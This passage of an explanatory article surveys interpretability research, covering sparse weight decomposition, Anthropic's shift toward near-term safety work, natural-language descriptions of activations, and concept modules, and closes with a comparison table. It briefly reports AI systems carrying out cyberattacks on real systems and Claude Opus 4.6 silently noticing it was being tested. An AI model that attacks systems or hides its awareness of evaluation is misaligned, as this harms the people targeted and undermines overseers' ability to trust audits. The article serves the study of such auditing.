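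In most of these experiments, Yan and colleagues rewrote only one table in the model. The resulting circuit shows which paths through that table matter for a task, but everything before and after the table remains dense. The team also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 Small, but the small errors added up, and the team had to retrain the nonzero values. They measured circuits by size and effect on the task, which leaves open whether people find the new units easier to understand than neurons.

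### From mechanisms to descriptions in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from trying to explain a whole network. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behavior, but according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favors work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

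Lindsey's main reasons are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading their output. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved seriously, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems. Investigators need to find out what led to a particular action, and they can often do so without a full account of the model.

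Instead of fully explaining a model, researchers can translate its internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. The description therefore has to contain information about the activations, but training does not directly reward it for being true or clear to a person.

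In practice, the descriptions were often useful. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the descriptions than without them.

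Anthropic's change of priorities is evidence about what helps with today's dense models under time pressure. It is weak evidence about whether built-in structure works, because the team had to investigate existing models. The descriptions also show what information is present at one point in the computation, not how the model uses it.

### The reply from those who build structure in

Madsen and colleagues argue that explaining a model after training fails because ordinary training never creates the structure such explanations rely on. The model learns to predict text, and nothing makes its internal parts match human concepts or ensures that a description of those parts matches the computation. They add that two equally accurate models can work differently inside. Each new dense model may therefore need a new explanation, whereas all models trained with their library share the same list of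 concepts.

The argument applies well to text descriptions, since the model doesn't use them to compute its answer, but less well to neurons, which are part of the computation and which researchers can change directly. Neurons have no agreed set of names, though, and someone has to check every description of them.

But the guarantee of built-in structure is narrow. Madsen and colleagues say it covers particular questions about the output and doesn't make every neuron and attention head understandable. A user of Steerling-8B can learn that "soccer" raised the score for "goal". To learn why the model activated "soccer", the user has to explain a dense transformer after training, as with any other model.

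| Option | What becomes simpler | Cost | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of small experts | The path each token takes | Many more experts to examine | Argument from the design |
| Two streams (Kerce and Fox) | Which kind of layer wrote what, and how heads mix | Loss 2.5 to 8 percent higher, plus about 3.5 percent for splitting the stream | Network measurements |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | The last step before the output | 4 percent of parameters and a small, fixed penalty | 9 people named word lists and 8 rated names |
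| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | The list of neurons needed for a task | No retraining, but a new search for each task | Interventions on the model |
| Neuron descriptions (Tigges and colleagues) | What each neuron does when strongly active | AI agents have to investigate each neuron | A language model used the descriptions |
| Sparse weight decomposition (Yan and colleagues) | Connections within the rewritten tables | Little or no data, but some approximation error | Circuit size and interventions |
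| Text descriptions (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | What information the activations hold | Training two more copies of the model | Researchers' audits and AI agents |

Anyone inspecting an existing model can use only the last four options, unless they can retrain it. Someone training a new model can combine approaches, for example by adding a concept module and then studying the neurons that activate each concept. To test whether the module is worth adding, researchers could train two models to equal loss, one with the module and one without. One group of people would get the first model's concept contributions, and another would get descriptions of the second model's most influential neurons. Both groups would then predict their model's output on new text and look for its mistakes.
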